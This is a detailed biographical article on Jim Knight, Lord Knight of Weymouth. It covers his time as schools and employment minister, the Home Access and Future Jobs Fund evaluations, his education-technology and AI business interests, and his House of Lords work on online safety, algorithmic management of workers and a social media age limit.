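# Jim Knight, Lord Knight of Weymouth: schools minister, education-technology executive and speaker on AI in the House of Lords

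## Member of Parliament and minister, 2001–2010

Jim Knight, Lord Knight of Weymouth, is a British Labour politician who was schools minister from 2006 to 2009 and employment minister from 2009 to 2010. He has sat in the House of Lords since 2010, where he now speaks on online safety, software that manages workers, and artificial intelligence. He has also built a second career in education technology.

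The UK Parliament has two chambers. Voters in each constituency elect one member of Parliament (MP) to the House of Commons, and the party that commands a majority there forms the government. Most members of the unelected House of Lords are life peers, whom the monarch appoints on the prime minister's advice and whose titles their children do not inherit. Ministers can come from either House. A secretary of state heads a department and sits in the Cabinet, the committee of senior ministers that the prime minister chairs. Ministers of state, the rank Knight reached, come next, followed by parliamentary under-secretaries. Ministers and the opposition's official spokespeople make up the "front bench". Other members do much of their work in select committees, which take evidence on a subject and report on it. A select committee has members from one House, while a joint committee has members from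 both.

Knight entered the Commons at 36 after working outside Westminster. After Cambridge he managed a college arts centre in Basingstoke, then directed another in West Wiltshire. From 1991 he spent ten years as a director of Dentons Directories, which HuffPost UK's *Jim Knight* describes as a small publisher of telephone directories. He also sat on the town council in Frome, Somerset, and on Mendip District Council, where he led the Labour group.

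Knight first stood in South Dorset in 1997 and lost by 77 votes. He won by 153 votes in 2001, when South Dorset was the only seat Labour took from the Conservatives. In 2005 he held it by 1,812 votes, though his share of the vote was slightly smaller than in 2001. That May he became a junior minister for rural affairs, landscape and biodiversity.

A year later, on 5 May 2006, Tony Blair made him minister of state for schools. Gordon Brown kept him in the job after becoming prime minister in June 2007, but moved it to a new Department for Children, Schools and Families under Ed Balls. Knight left the post on 5 June 2009. HuffPost UK's profile calls him the longest-serving schools minister "in the last Labour government", which was in office from 1997 to 2010. The Conservative Nick Gibb later held the post for much longer.

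### Home Access

Knight's largest technology project began in January 2007 at BETT, the annual education technology show in London, where he announced a taskforce on home access to computers and the internet. He chaired the taskforce, which his department ran jointly with Becta, the government's agency for technology in schools. It met five times between March 2007 and April 2008. The Home Access Taskforce's final report, *Extending Opportunity* (2008), lists 27 members, including head teachers, child-safety campaigners, an academic and ten people from companies that sold computers, software or connections, among them Microsoft, Dell, Intel and BT. There was a practical reason to include the companies, since any scheme would need cheap packages, but their membership also meant that potential sellers helped decide whether the state should subsidise the purchase.

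At the next BETT, in January 2008, Knight argued for home computer access on grounds of fairness. More than a million children had no computer at home, and he said his other plans for technology in schools would leave them further behind. "We have to find a way to make access universal," he said, according to the Department for Children, Schools and Families' *All parents to get regular online reports on their children's progress* (2008). He redirected £30 million of existing money towards low-income families over three years. He also launched a £600,000 trial in about 50 schools, partly to find out how large a subsidy poorer families would need before they would buy.

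The taskforce reported in July 2008. It argued that home computers helped children learn and that the children without them were mostly poor. Citing a 2007 review commissioned by the UK Online Centres, it said the number of people online had reached a "plateau", with little or no growth since late 2004. It also argued that prices were falling but would not fall fast enough to bring in low-income families. The taskforce called this a market failure and asked the government to pay.

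The evidence for the first step was weaker than the summary suggested. Some studies the taskforce cited found that pupils who used a home computer for schoolwork did better, while leisure use was associated with lower attainment. This is one reason the taskforce wanted funding for cost barriers to be matched by equal effort to help families and schools use the computers well and to persuade parents of their value. It aimed for universal access within five years and proposed means-tested "Education Technology Allowances", which could reach just over a million families if the government set the income limit at £15,000 a year.

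*Bid to bridge the digital divide* (2008), in the teachers' magazine Tes, reported that two taskforce members feared teachers would get too little support. They were RM, the biggest supplier of computers to England's schools, and the National Governors' Association. Tes's parent company later employed Knight. Sonia Livingstone, a social psychologist on the taskforce, pointed out that many poor homes had no space to work, or no phone line.

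In September 2008 the government announced the Home Access programme, which had a budget of £300 million and was run by Becta. Knight returned to BETT in January 2009 to promote it. He said technology could be a "Trojan horse" that brought learning and services to parents as well as children, Kobie reported in *School tech a 'trojan horse' for families*. He also announced that Microsoft would pay for a foundation to support the scheme, without giving a sum, and urged other firms to follow. The Register called the programme a "pork barrel" in *UK schools chief begs for Home Access scheme cash* and asked where the money would come from.

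Pilots began in Oldham and Suffolk within weeks. The national roll-out followed in late 2009, after Knight had left the department. Families applied, and those that qualified received a payment card loaded with the grant, to spend with an approved supplier. The full package was worth £528 and covered a computer, a year of broadband, software and support. To qualify, a family needed a child aged 7 to 14 who was eligible for free school meals. The taskforce had asked for a better test of need, but eligibility for free school meals was easy to check because the department already held the data.

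SQW's *Evaluation of the Home Access programme* is the official account of the scheme. SQW, a consultancy, worked on it with the pollsters Ipsos MORI and the London Knowledge Lab, where Knight later became a visiting professor. Becta, the agency that ran the programme, itself commissioned the study in December 2008. The evaluators interviewed parents and children in 808 households in deprived areas before the roll-out and in 295 households after it. Spending cuts had reduced the second round. Two telephone surveys, each of 350 recipients, measured how many had really lacked access. The team also visited 15 schools during the roll-out, consulted officials and suppliers, and analysed Becta's records.

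By SQW's count the programme cost £194 million and reached 267,244 households, about 4.5 per cent of all those in England with dependent children. The average of £727 per household conceals a wide spread:

| Part of the programme | Households | Cost per household |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots | 8,991 | £1,462 |
| National roll-out, standard packages | 245,831 | £657 |
| Equipment for pupils with complex needs | 12,422 | £1,441 |
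| Whole programme | 267,244 | £727 |

The main weakness was targeting, as 55 per cent of the households already had both a computer and the internet before the grant. Most of these said the new computer was much better than their old one, but the spending on them did little to close the gap that Knight had described. Families without access got it about 2.8 years earlier on average because of the grant. After also allowing for families who bought a computer after hearing of the scheme, SQW put the net gain at 163,000 households, at a cost of £1,190 each. It credited the programme with about a third of the rise in internet access among households with children during 2010.

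Some of the hardest-to-reach families missed out because Becta printed the forms and publicity only in English. Pupils whose first language was not English made up 22 per cent of those on free school meals but received 7 per cent of the grants.

SQW reported that the programme had a net present value of £768 million, meaning that projected benefits exceeded costs by that much after discounting future sums. It calculated the figure by putting its own estimates of waste into a model that the accountants PricewaterhouseCoopers had built for the programme's business case. In PricewaterhouseCoopers' January 2010 version, 84 per cent of the benefits were higher future wages for the children, which depended on better results at school. When SQW wrote, nobody could yet observe such results for the national scheme.

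The £768 million is a forecast, and the only early check on it came from Oldham, where 290 pupils who had received a pilot package took their GCSEs, the exams at 16, in 2010. Thirty-six per cent of them got five good grades including English and maths, against 31 per cent of all the town's pupils on free school meals. But when SQW compared each pupil's score with the one predicted from earlier tests, the two groups looked virtually identical. The check covered only one town and one year, and the pupils had not had the computers for long.

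SQW also bluntly criticised the taskforce's premise that household internet take-up had levelled off. The July 2008 report appeared during the biggest rise in take-up for several years, so the plateau may already have ended. The taskforce's headline claim was that 35 per cent of "families" had no internet, but the figure was for households, many of them elderly people living without children. Among households with children, about 17 per cent lacked a computer and internet access in early 2008.

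Even so, SQW thought there was a sound case for intervening, because cost still kept the poorest families offline and children who got access sooner would benefit sooner. Its conditions were that the money should go to homes without access and that the scheme should include serious work on teaching and involving parents. The roll-out met neither condition. Becta objected that it couldn't verify whether a family already owned a computer, and that a child in a large family with an old computer might get very little time on it. Both points are fair, though SQW replied that even an unenforced rule would have deterred some families from applying. The plans for further work with schools and families ended after the announcement in May 2010 that Becta would close, and the department narrowed the programme to reducing cost. RM and the governors had worried about much the same thing two years earlier.

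### Online reports and national tests

Knight's other technology policy from the January 2008 speech was online reporting to parents. He expected every secondary school to let parents look up their child's achievement, progress, attendance, behaviour and special needs at any time, through a secure system, by September 2010. Primary schools had until 2012. Secondary schools first had to meet a simpler requirement, to report at least once a term, by September 2008. He argued that good systems could cut teachers' workload but were no substitute for regular contact with a teacher.

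Home Access mattered to online reporting because a parent without the internet could not read an online report. SQW found that more parents were logging on to school systems than in 2009, but staff in most of the schools it visited did not think that home computers had made parents more involved in their children's education.

In the summer of 2008 the marking of England's national tests, known as Sats, broke down. Pupils then sat the tests at 11 and 14. The Qualifications and Curriculum Authority, the public body that ran them, had hired a new contractor, ETS Europe, to handle the marking. A significant minority of papers missed the 8 July deadline, and some schools were still waiting for results in the autumn.

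Knight appeared before the Commons select committee on schools on 7 July, the day before the deadline, at a hearing already arranged for another inquiry. Over the following months, he and Balls argued that the authority ran the tests at arm's length from ministers, and that it should, because if ministers ran them, people might suspect tampering with results used to judge the government's record. In *Policy and delivery* (2009), the House of Commons Children, Schools and Families Committee, which had a Labour majority, concluded that the department had nonetheless "involved itself too much in the detail of delivery" and had constrained the authority's ability to make its own decisions.

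As schools minister Knight also defended the tests themselves, telling the BBC programme *Panorama* that children "don't notice hugely" that they are taking them. He retreated a little in the same interview, calling the tests a "snapshot" that need not be a huge deal. Tes responded by citing the authority's own research, which had found that pupils spent an average of ten hours a week preparing in the four months before the tests at 11. Knight sounded different in a Lords debate on 16 July 2026, when he urged the country to "stop building exam factories" (*Government Record on Education, Employment and Welfare*, 2026, in Hansard, the official record of Parliament).

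### The Future Jobs Fund

In June 2009 Brown moved Knight to the Department for Work and Pensions as minister of state for employment and welfare reform, and also made him minister for the South West. Knight attended Cabinet, which ministers of state do not normally do. One published biography dates the end of his attendance to 2011, but it must have ended when Labour left office on 11 May 2010.

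Britain was in recession after the financial crisis. In the July 2026 debate, Knight told the Lords that Brown had given him two tasks: to prevent the "scarring effect" of long-term youth unemployment, meaning the lasting damage to young people's prospects, and to get the headline rate down in time for the 2010 election. Knight said the department's most senior civil servant had told him that this would "defy history" and was impossible, but that "he was wrong".

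The main instrument was the Future Jobs Fund, which the government had launched before Knight arrived. The Learning and Work Institute records that the department pledged 150,000 temporary paid jobs for unemployed young people and people in disadvantaged areas. Each job lasted six months. The department contributed £6,500 towards each one, according to New Deal of the Mind (2023), a charity that used the money to place young people in the creative industries.

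The fund mattered most in areas with the fewest other jobs. An independent evaluation, the Learning and Work Institute's *Future Jobs Fund*, looked at claimants aged 18 to 24 who had been on unemployment benefit for six months or more. Of those who left benefit, 22 per cent moved into one of the fund's jobs. The share rose to 44 per cent in the busiest months and reached 60 per cent in the areas with the fewest vacancies. The evaluators estimated the net cost to government at £3,946 per participant, or a little over £9,000 for each person who ended up in a job.

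The Conservative–Liberal Democrat coalition closed the scheme after the 2010 election. Ministers, including David Cameron, dismissed it as a waste of money, and it was described as "one of the most ineffective jobs schemes there's been". Of those who started between October 2009 and March 2010, 42.6 per cent were claiming benefit 17 months later, according to the Department for Work and Pensions (2012). But that figure has no comparison group, so it does not show how many of them would have been claiming without the fund.

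The department's own impact study tried to answer that question. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Impacts and Costs and Benefits of the Future Jobs Fund* (2012) came out in November 2012, more than two years after the decision to close the scheme. Two years after starting, participants were 16 per cent less likely to be on benefits than they would otherwise have been, and 27 per cent more likely to be in a job without a subsidy, as summarised by Ali (2012), in *Future Jobs Fund vindicated*. NIESR's *The Future Jobs Fund*, a commentary from the National Institute of Economic and Social Research, sets out the study's costs and benefits for each participant:

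- participants gained about £4,000;
- employers gained about £6,850;
- the Exchequer lost about £3,100;
- society as a whole therefore gained about £7,750.

NIESR called these results exceptionally positive for a labour market programme. But the largest item is the gain to employers from six months of subsidised work, so the total depends a good deal on how the department valued that work. An outside economist reviewed the method for estimating the effect on jobs and benefits but did not have access to the data. Only the department's staff checked the cost-benefit sums.

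Knight's 2026 account mostly fits this evidence. He quoted the £7,750 figure correctly, and he was right that the coalition scrapped the fund before publishing the study. His claim that the fund created "some 150,000 jobs" is less well supported, because that was the number pledged, and Ali puts the number of young people who took part at about 100,000.

In Hansard's *Unemployment* (2011), he told the Lords that the coalition had "inherited falling youth unemployment". He blamed the rise since then on its cuts, including the end of the fund and of the allowances that had helped poorer teenagers stay in education. The later study supports him on the fund's value to those who took part, but it does not establish how much of the national rise came from closing it.

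### Defeat and peerage

Knight lost South Dorset to the Conservative Richard Drax by 7,443 votes at the May 2010 general election, and his share of the vote fell by 11.4 percentage points. He then co-ordinated the unsuccessful Labour leadership campaign of Ed Balls, his former secretary of state. On 23 June 2010 he became a life peer as Baron Knight of Weymouth, through the honours list that follows the end of a Parliament. Unlike ministers, ordinary members of the Lords may take paid work outside Parliament, but they must list these roles, known as declared interests, in a public register and mention them when they speak on a related matter.

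## Work in education technology since 2010

At the end of May 2010, Knight was looking for a job that would use what he had learned about schools as a minister, according to Tes' *Arise, Lord Jim... former schools minister picks up a peerage* (2010). The peerage gave him a seat in Parliament but no salary, because most members of the Lords receive only a daily allowance. For the next four years he combined front-bench politics with consultancy.

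Knight spoke for Labour in the Lords on work and pensions from October 2010 to September 2011, and on environment, food and rural affairs from October 2011. *Lord Knight of Weymouth*, a page on Parallel Parliament, which republishes parliamentary records, gives these dates. Neither brief covered schools, so he was not Labour's official spokesman on the market where most of his clients worked.

He advised those clients on technology in education and employment. HuffPost UK names seven of them from his time as environment spokesman, including Apple Europe, ITN Consulting and TSL Education, the publisher of Tes. Until October 2014, Knight was a director of another client, Step-A International, which advised on education technology overseas. He ran his self-employed work through Egale Limited, a company he part-owned. The House of Lords' *Register of Lords' Interests* for November 2014 lists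 GSMA, the mobile phone operators' trade body, and the Campaign for Learning among Egale's other customers.

### TES Global

In 2011 Knight joined the advisory board of TSL Education, which sold recruitment services to schools and ran a website where teachers shared lesson materials. The company became TES Global in 2014. By then Lord Adonis, another former Labour schools minister, was also on the board, and was a director of RM, the school computer supplier.

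On 1 April 2014 Knight became full-time managing director of online learning at TSL Education. The company announced that he would give up his front-bench post to take the job, though Parallel Parliament dates the end of that post to 18 July.

In spring 2015 TES Global made him chief education adviser, to advise on training courses and classroom resources. The company said the post also recognised "the important public advocacy role he plays" for it. The announcement is undated, but it mentions the recent purchase of the job site Unijobs, which EdSurge's *TES Global Acquires Higher Education Job Site Unijobs* (2015) dates to 13 April, and the company was using his new title by 3 June.

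Tes still gave his title as chief education adviser in February 2016. He later became chief education and external officer, responsible for all corporate communications and for the teacher-training business, according to the undated biography *Jim Knight, The Rt Hon Lord Knight of Weymouth*. He left in March 2021. "Adviser" understates his role over those seven years, because he was an executive for most of them and managed the company's public image for part of that time while sitting in Parliament.

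The teacher-training business was Tes Institute. As managing director, Knight had built an online platform for the professional development of working teachers, and his biography on the website of the Foundation for Education Development (FED) credits him with co-founding the institute in 2014. However, a large part of the institute came from the company's purchase in June 2015 of Hibernia College UK, the British arm of an Irish online college. TES Global noted at the time that the British arm already had accredited courses and a "good" grade from the inspectorate, Ofsted. Humphreys reported in *Hibernia College sells UK e-learning subsidiary* that it was four years old and had developed "straight to teaching", a programme that took people already working in schools to qualified teacher status. Tes Institute still offers the programme under the same name.

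The FED biography also calls Tes Institute the fifth-largest qualifier of teachers in England, without giving a source. The independent figures are too narrow to confirm that:

- The PIE News' *TES acquires teacher training courses college* (2015) put enrolment at Hibernia College UK at over 1,000 students a year, but the total mixes trainee teachers with people on preparation and development courses.
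- The Department for Education's *TES INSTITUTE LIMITED* covers a single route, a teaching apprenticeship, which 53 of 60 apprentices passed in 2023–24.

Tes Institute claims to have qualified 3,131 teachers in all. Its parent company, Tes Global (2019), described it only as "one of the UK's largest qualifiers of teachers". It was clearly a substantial provider, but the claim that it ranked fifth comes from Knight's own biographies.

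Knight also wrote regularly for Tes, which his employer owned, and was cautious about technology in his early columns. In January 2016 he argued that no amount of technology or artificial intelligence would replace a great teacher. A week later he wrote that nurturing teachers' talent might do more for school staff than any amount of "ed tech".

By February he was more hopeful. He thought that "flipped learning", in which pupils meet new material at home and use lesson time to work on it, could help to end the long argument over whether schools should teach knowledge or skills. Flipped learning usually needs a computer and an internet connection at home, which Home Access had tried to provide. In another Tes column that month, he said he wanted technology to "take care of the boring stuff" so that teachers could teach. In April 2019 he told Tes readers that technology might not solve every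 problem but that schools had to embrace it.

After leaving the company, he went further in a Spectator article headlined "We need more technology in classrooms – not less". He wrote that roughly a third of teachers left within five years of qualifying, so better training would not improve schools quickly enough. This was a change of emphasis from January 2016.

In an interview for the American education-technology association ISTE, *Lord Jim Knight describes his dedication to a noble cause* (Randles, 2015), Knight gave a practical example of what he had in mind. Essa Academy in Bolton had replaced textbooks with iPads, and interactive whiteboards with cheaper plasma screens and Apple TV. Its teachers made their own textbooks on Apple's iTunes U, which Knight said saved "a fortune" in payments to publishers and photocopier companies. He gave no figures for the savings or for pupils' results.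 Randles disclosed in the introduction that Apple Europe had been one of Knight's clients. The other school he praised, School 21 in east London, had built its curriculum around spoken language and drama, with no special use of technology.

Knight also told Randles that Home Access had "achieved its learning objectives". SQW's evaluation does not support so firm a claim.

### Digital inclusion

Knight's charity work had similar aims to Home Access. From 2011 to 2016 he chaired the Tinder Foundation, now the Good Things Foundation, which works to reduce social and digital exclusion. In the same years he was an unpaid director of Apps for Good, a charity for young people without access to digital technology, and an unpaid trustee of the Nominet Trust. From 2020 to 2023, according to UK Parliament's *Lord Knight of Weymouth*, he chaired the Centre for Accelerating Social Technology, which helps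 charities adopt digital tools.

As a minister, Knight had concentrated on the cost of a computer and an internet connection as the barrier to getting online. In May 2018 he argued in Tes that a pupil could have both and still be shut out, because too much online material is too difficult for children to read.

### Current roles

Knight is a director and part-owner of Suklaa, an education consultancy. He registered an interest in it in September 2020, six months before he left TES Global. Most of his other current posts date from after he left. The table is based on Consolidate's *Lord Knight of Weymouth*, a copy of his register entries. The newest entry in that copy dates from March 2025, so the table may miss later changes. "Paid" means that Knight registered the role as a directorship or as earnings, and "unpaid" means that he registered it as non-financial.

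| Organisation | What it does | Knight's role | Paid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suklaa | Advises education and technology companies | Director and part-owner, since 2020 | Paid |
| E-ACT | Runs a group of academies, which are state-funded schools outside council control | Chair, since 2021 | Unpaid |
| Century-Tech | Sells AI software that tailors work to each pupil | Director since 2021, now chair | Paid |
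| GoBubble | Connects classrooms around the world | Non-executive director, since 2021 | Paid |
| Educate Ventures Research | Advises schools and teachers on AI | Director, since 2021 | Unpaid |
| Council of British International Schools | Represents British schools abroad | Chair, since 2023 | Paid |
| Pearson | Publishes textbooks and awards qualifications | Member of its qualifications advisory board, since 2023 | Paid |
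| Good Future Foundation | Helps teachers to understand AI | Trustee, since 2024 | Unpaid |
| STEM Learning | Trains science, maths and computing teachers | Chair, since 2024 | Paid |
| DGA Group | Advises companies worldwide, including on public affairs | Senior adviser, since 2025 | Paid, through Suklaa |

Knight's most direct commercial interest in AI is Century-Tech, where Companies House records him as a director from 14 September 2021. He has less direct interests through the clients of Suklaa. These include Goodnotes, a maker of note-taking software that he has declared as an interest in a Lords debate on AI, and, until October 2023, Merlyn Mind, the developer of a digital assistant for teachers. Other clients sell to schools or, like the international group Nord Anglia Education, run them.

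His involvement with AI began outside education. He co-founded xRapid, a French and American business that uses Apple devices and AI to read microscope samples. Its software checks blood for malaria and air for asbestos fibres and mould spores. He gave up his last registered role there in November 2023.

### Declaring interests

Until 2025 peers had to register and declare unpaid roles as well as paid ones. On 5 March 2025 the House agreed to end both requirements for unpaid roles from the following month. Baroness Manningham-Buller, who chaired the committee that proposed the change, argued that the old rules required too much paperwork for a small gain in transparency, and that several members had broken them by accident (Hansard, 2025). In *Behind closed doors*, an investigation for The Observer, Neilan and Riley (2025) counted 3,738 unpaid interests that peers had registered before the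 change.

The rule on paid interests became stricter at the same time. Peers could previously refer the House to "my interests as set out in the register", but they must now name the interest aloud. Hansard records that the government's chief whip, Lord Kennedy of Southwark, reminded them of this in June 2025. According to Parallel Parliament's *Written Questions* (2026), when a peer has an interest in the subject of a written question, a symbol beside the question leads readers to the details.

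Under these rules Knight has to name Century-Tech when he speaks about AI in schools. He can leave out E-ACT, Educate Ventures Research and the Good Future Foundation, although the last two exist partly or wholly to advise on AI. Before the change, he had declared those two along with Century-Tech in a debate on the Data (Use and Access) Bill. He told peers that because of these interests he had been "unsure whether to support Amendment 141, let alone speak to it" (Parallel Parliament, *Lord Knight of Weymouth debates involving the Department for Business and Trade*), but he went on to speak to it.

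A separate rule bars peers from lobbying ministers or Parliament for a paying client, or advising the client on how to do so. They may still argue for a policy that would help a client, provided the aim is not to benefit that client alone. So Knight can call for more AI in schools while he chairs Century-Tech, but he cannot press ministers to give the company a contract.

The anti-corruption group Transparency International UK (2026) thinks this line is far too loose. In June 2026 it counted 128 peers with paid political advisory roles that it considered a lobbying risk. It wants peers either to give up any interest in firms that lobby for clients or to leave the House. Its article does not mention Knight, but his work for DGA Group, which he registered as advising its staff "in their public affairs work", is in the same broad area.

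Defenders of the present system reply that the Lords benefits from members who are also active outside it. Manningham-Buller said that the House wants its members to have a wide range of interests. In the same debate, the Conservative Lord Hamilton of Epsom said he hoped charity trustees would keep declaring the role voluntarily, because it "adds to the authority with which they speak".

Knight's written questions give some support to each side. In February 2025 he asked what it would cost English schools to replace computers because of Windows 11, an expense that the chair of an academy trust could anticipate. The government replied that schools could keep older machines secure for $1 each in the first year, rising to $4 in the third. In July 2025 he asked whether the government would publish in full its assessment of how Oak National Academy, a public body that gives schools free lesson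 materials, affects the market. Teachers and taxpayers had good reason to want the assessment published, and so did companies that compete with Oak.

Knight promoted classroom technology as a minister before any of these companies employed him, so payment cannot explain where his enthusiasm for it came from. It could still make him slower to change his mind. Century-Tech earns more if schools buy more AI software, and he chairs E-ACT, a trust that has to decide whether such software is worth the money.

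## Online safety and workplace algorithms in the Lords, 2019–2026

In November 2024 Knight complained that most peers leave technology law to "a small group of usual suspects", in which he included himself (Parallel Parliament, *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)*, 2024). He had come to the subject through two committees.

### Two committees

The first was the House of Lords Select Committee on Democracy and Digital Technologies, appointed in June 2019 and chaired by the film producer Lord Puttnam. It made 45 recommendations in *Digital Technology and the Resurrection of Trust* (2020). The committee wanted social media platforms to be accountable for the content their algorithms promote and to face sanctions when harmful posts spread virally. It also wanted companies to audit those algorithms, for example to show that they did not discriminate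 against particular groups. It reasoned that a company that ranks and recommends posts is making editorial decisions, even if it doesn't write the posts.

The Lords did not debate the report until March 2022. Lord Lipsey, a Labour member of the committee, told the House that some of its ideas had already been taken up. The committee had asked Parliament to set up a joint committee on online safety, and he said the one that examined the draft Online Safety Bill "flowed directly from our work" (Parallel Parliament, 2022).

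Knight joined that joint committee in July 2021, according to the parliamentary tracking website TheyWorkForYou. The committee reported in December. It thought the draft bill's main focus on search engines and sites where users post material left large gaps. The bill the government introduced in March 2022 also covered commercial pornography sites and fraudulent paid advertising. The joint committee had asked for both additions, as had campaigners and other committees.

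### The Online Safety Bill

Knight set out his view of the Online Safety Bill on 1 February 2023 at second reading, the debate on a bill's general principles. He began by declaring his work with GoBubble, which provided social media filtering. The speech is in Parallel Parliament's *Online Safety Bill Debate*.

Knight argued that online harm comes both from people who post harmful material and from platform systems that personalise and amplify it. Facebook, Instagram and YouTube make their money from advertising, so their owners design them to hold people's attention for as long as possible. By his figures, Meta and Alphabet took 44 per cent of the world's advertising spending in 2021. "The machines have no ethics; they have business objectives," he said. If disturbing content keeps someone watching, the software will supply more of it. His example was Molly Russell, a 14-year-old who died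 in 2017 after viewing large amounts of self-harm material online. A coroner later found that the material had contributed to her death.

Knight thought that taking down bad posts one at a time would not be enough. He wanted the law to govern "freedom of reach" as much as freedom of speech, by regulating how far a system spreads a post as well as whether the post may exist. He also thought better protection would help free expression, because abuse already silences many people, especially women and girls.

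The government accepted only part of this. In July 2023 Lord Parkinson of Whitley Bay, the minister taking the bill through the Lords, argued that a feature of a website can do harm only through the content it presents. "But the content may not be harmful," Knight replied. Parkinson agreed, but maintained that the bill already dealt with the way platforms spread content. Parallel Parliament's *All 18 Debates between Lord Knight of Weymouth and Lord Parkinson* records the exchange. The disagreement mattered in practice because a stream of videos that are each harmless can keep a child awake half the night, and a law organised around types of harmful content does not easily cover that.

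Knight was by then speaking from Labour's front bench, and in the same month he backed an amendment on small but dangerous sites. The bill reserved some of its heaviest duties for "category 1" services, which had to meet one threshold for number of users and another for functions. In Amendment 245, Baroness Morgan of Cotes, a former Conservative culture secretary, proposed changing "and" to "or", so that meeting either threshold would be enough. Knight called this a "no-brainer". He argued that if size always counted, Ofcom, the communications regulator, would have to include many more services to be sure of covering the ones that worried it.

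Parkinson answered that the change could catch a local community forum just because it offered livestreaming, or a large public-interest site with few functions. Ofcom had warned that looser rules might invite legal challenges. Small sites would in any case have to act against illegal content and protect children. Peers passed the amendment, which Knight supported, and the Act allows ministers to define category 1 by functions alone. But the thresholds ministers set in 2025 include a minimum number of users for every category 1 service.

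He had a clearer success over Ofcom's power to inspect companies' systems remotely. He pressed Parkinson, the minister, to keep the question open, and Parkinson brought forward a change at third reading in September 2023. Knight welcomed it but still wanted assurances that Ofcom would use the power proportionately, for a limited time and with regard for users' privacy.

Knight also proposed a body to speak for children who use online services. Parkinson thought it would duplicate the work of the Children's Commissioner for England. He also pointed to Ofcom's own research with children and to "super-complaints", which allow approved organisations to raise systemic problems. Knight replied that he was less interested in people representing children's interests than in children "being heard directly". He withdrew the amendment when Parkinson offered to discuss the idea with the commissioner.

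### Managing workers by algorithm

Knight's interest in work went back at least to his year as employment minister. By late 2023 he co-chaired the All-Party Parliamentary Group on the Future of Work with the Conservative MP Matt Warman. Such groups are informal and have no powers, but they give outside organisations a way to get proposals before Parliament. One such organisation, a research body called the Institute for the Future of Work, drafted amendments to the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Bill with the group's help.

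The bill gave the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) new powers over technology companies with "strategic market status", meaning substantial and entrenched power in a digital market. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, moved the institute's amendments in committee in 2024, and Knight spoke in support. They would have had the CMA look beyond competition in four ways:

- It would have taken account of effects on UK workers when deciding whether a digital activity had a sufficient link to the UK.
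- It could have asked a designated company to assess its effects on work and share the results.
- It could have intervened in a market because of certain harms to work, as well as harms to competition.
- It could have required a company to assess how its algorithms affected society and the environment, including working conditions.

The institute had already designed a model assessment. It covered ten aspects of good work, including fair pay, dignity and autonomy, and was meant to involve workers and their representatives from the design stage onwards.

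Knight's own speech was about algorithmic management, the use of software to hire, direct, measure or dismiss workers. He drew on *The Amazonian Era*, the institute's report on logistics. He said that Amazon's drivers knock and leave because they have no time to check that anyone is in, and that workers in big warehouses wear devices that monitor how long their toilet breaks last. Exam markers had told him that software managed them by how many scripts they got through, although marking needs knowledge and reflection. He gave no estimate of how common these practices were. He also complained that there is plenty of data on people as consumers of digital services but "very little data" on them as workers.

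Knight compared the present with the Industrial Revolution, which created wealth and new goods but did great harm to workers and the environment. Parliament took "quite a while" to pass the Factory Acts, which limited working hours and set safety rules, and he feared it was making the same mistake. The government had held an international summit on AI safety in November 2023, and Knight said it had "totally ignored" the risks to workers. Trade unions grew up in response to the factories, but they have few members in the digital economy, so he wanted the law to set minimum standards. He cited foreign precedents that put the burden of proof on companies. One of them, the US Algorithmic Accountability Act, was a bill that Congress had not passed.

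Viscount Camrose, the minister, agreed "wholeheartedly" that it was important to understand these effects. But he thought this work lay outside the CMA's remit and that the CMA would lack the tools to deal with any problems it found. He said it could pass relevant information to other regulators, such as the Information Commissioner or those that oversee employment law. Knight asked whether the CMA could at least request an assessment of algorithmic harm. Camrose said it could, but he believed the purpose had to be understanding anti-competitive behaviour, and he offered to take advice.

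The amendments did not become law, and Camrose's objection had some merit. The new regime was aimed at a handful of very large companies, so it would not have covered most employers that manage staff by software. Knight argued that the government had promised an employment bill for years without producing one, so peers had to use the digital bills in front of them. That explains his choice of bill, but a competition regulator would still have been poorly suited to protecting working conditions.

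### A social media age limit

In January 2026 the Lords debated how to protect children from social media, and Knight took the less popular side. He had co-signed Amendment 91 to the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Bill, from the Conservative Baroness Penn, which would have required official guidance on screen use in nurseries and other early-years settings. Parallel Parliament's *Children’s Wellbeing and Schools Bill* (2026) records that Penn withdrew it after the minister, Baroness Smith of Malvern, promised to change the statutory framework for those settings by April 2027.

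Most of the debate was about Amendment 94A, from Lord Nash, a former Conservative schools minister. It would have given the government 12 months to make social media companies keep out under-16s, using "highly effective" age checks. Nash said many teenagers spend at least five hours a day on social media, and he had sent peers a summary of over 50 studies linking excessive use to harm. He thought better enforcement of the Online Safety Act could not solve the problem, because the Act deals with harmful content only after someone has seen it, and there is too much of it to remove in time. Australia had introduced an age limit in December 2025, and Nash argued that its age checks were accurate. He also said parents were arguing with their children every day and wanted "a line in the sand".

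Baroness Cass, a paediatrician, supported him on precautionary grounds. She said that when hospitals have concerns about a clinician's competence, they suspend the clinician before investigating.

Knight agreed that social media harms children and is "addictive by design". In Parallel Parliament's *Children’s Wellbeing and Schools Bill Debate* (2026), he said he was attracted to a ban on addictive design, which would protect adults too. This position followed from his 2023 speech. He feared that an age limit would push children towards gaming platforms, the dark web or virtual private networks (VPNs), which can disguise a user's location, and that it would cut some 15-year-olds off from news just as the government was lowering the voting age to 16. Molly Russell's father and several children's charities opposed a blanket ban for similar reasons. Knight therefore backed the three-month consultation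 the government announced that week, but asked for action within Nash's 12 months.

Knight's weakest objection was that the amendment would cover all social media, including WhatsApp, which teenagers use to keep in touch with their families, and Pinterest, which some need for GCSE art. Nash replied that ministers and Parliament would decide which services to exclude. Baroness Berger, a Labour supporter of the amendment, later pointed Knight to the subsection that gave ministers this power. Nash also responded well to Knight's argument that parents should set limits at home, saying that the children most at risk often live in households where nobody does.

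The research was inconclusive. Berger cited work by the University of Manchester and University College London that gave "some confidence" that social media was damaging young people's mental health. Lord Tarassenko, a crossbencher, pointed out that nobody had run a randomised trial of a ban or restriction among healthy under-18s. A trial in Bradford was about to test a daily limit of one hour and a night-time curfew on 4,000 pupils, but its full results were not due until summer 2027. Those who wanted to act at once were relying as much on precaution as on evidence, and Knight's prediction that children would move to worse places was also largely untested.

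The amendment passed by 261 votes to 150 (UK Parliament, *Children’s Wellbeing and Schools Bill*, 2026). Knight was one of 134 Labour peers who voted against it with the government, while only two Labour peers voted for it. In March MPs rejected the amendment by 307 to 173 and gave ministers a more flexible power instead (Newswav, *Social media ban for under 16s rejected after Commons vote*). Peers then backed Nash again, by 266 to 141 (The Independent, *House of Lords backs UK social media ban for under-16s*, 2026).

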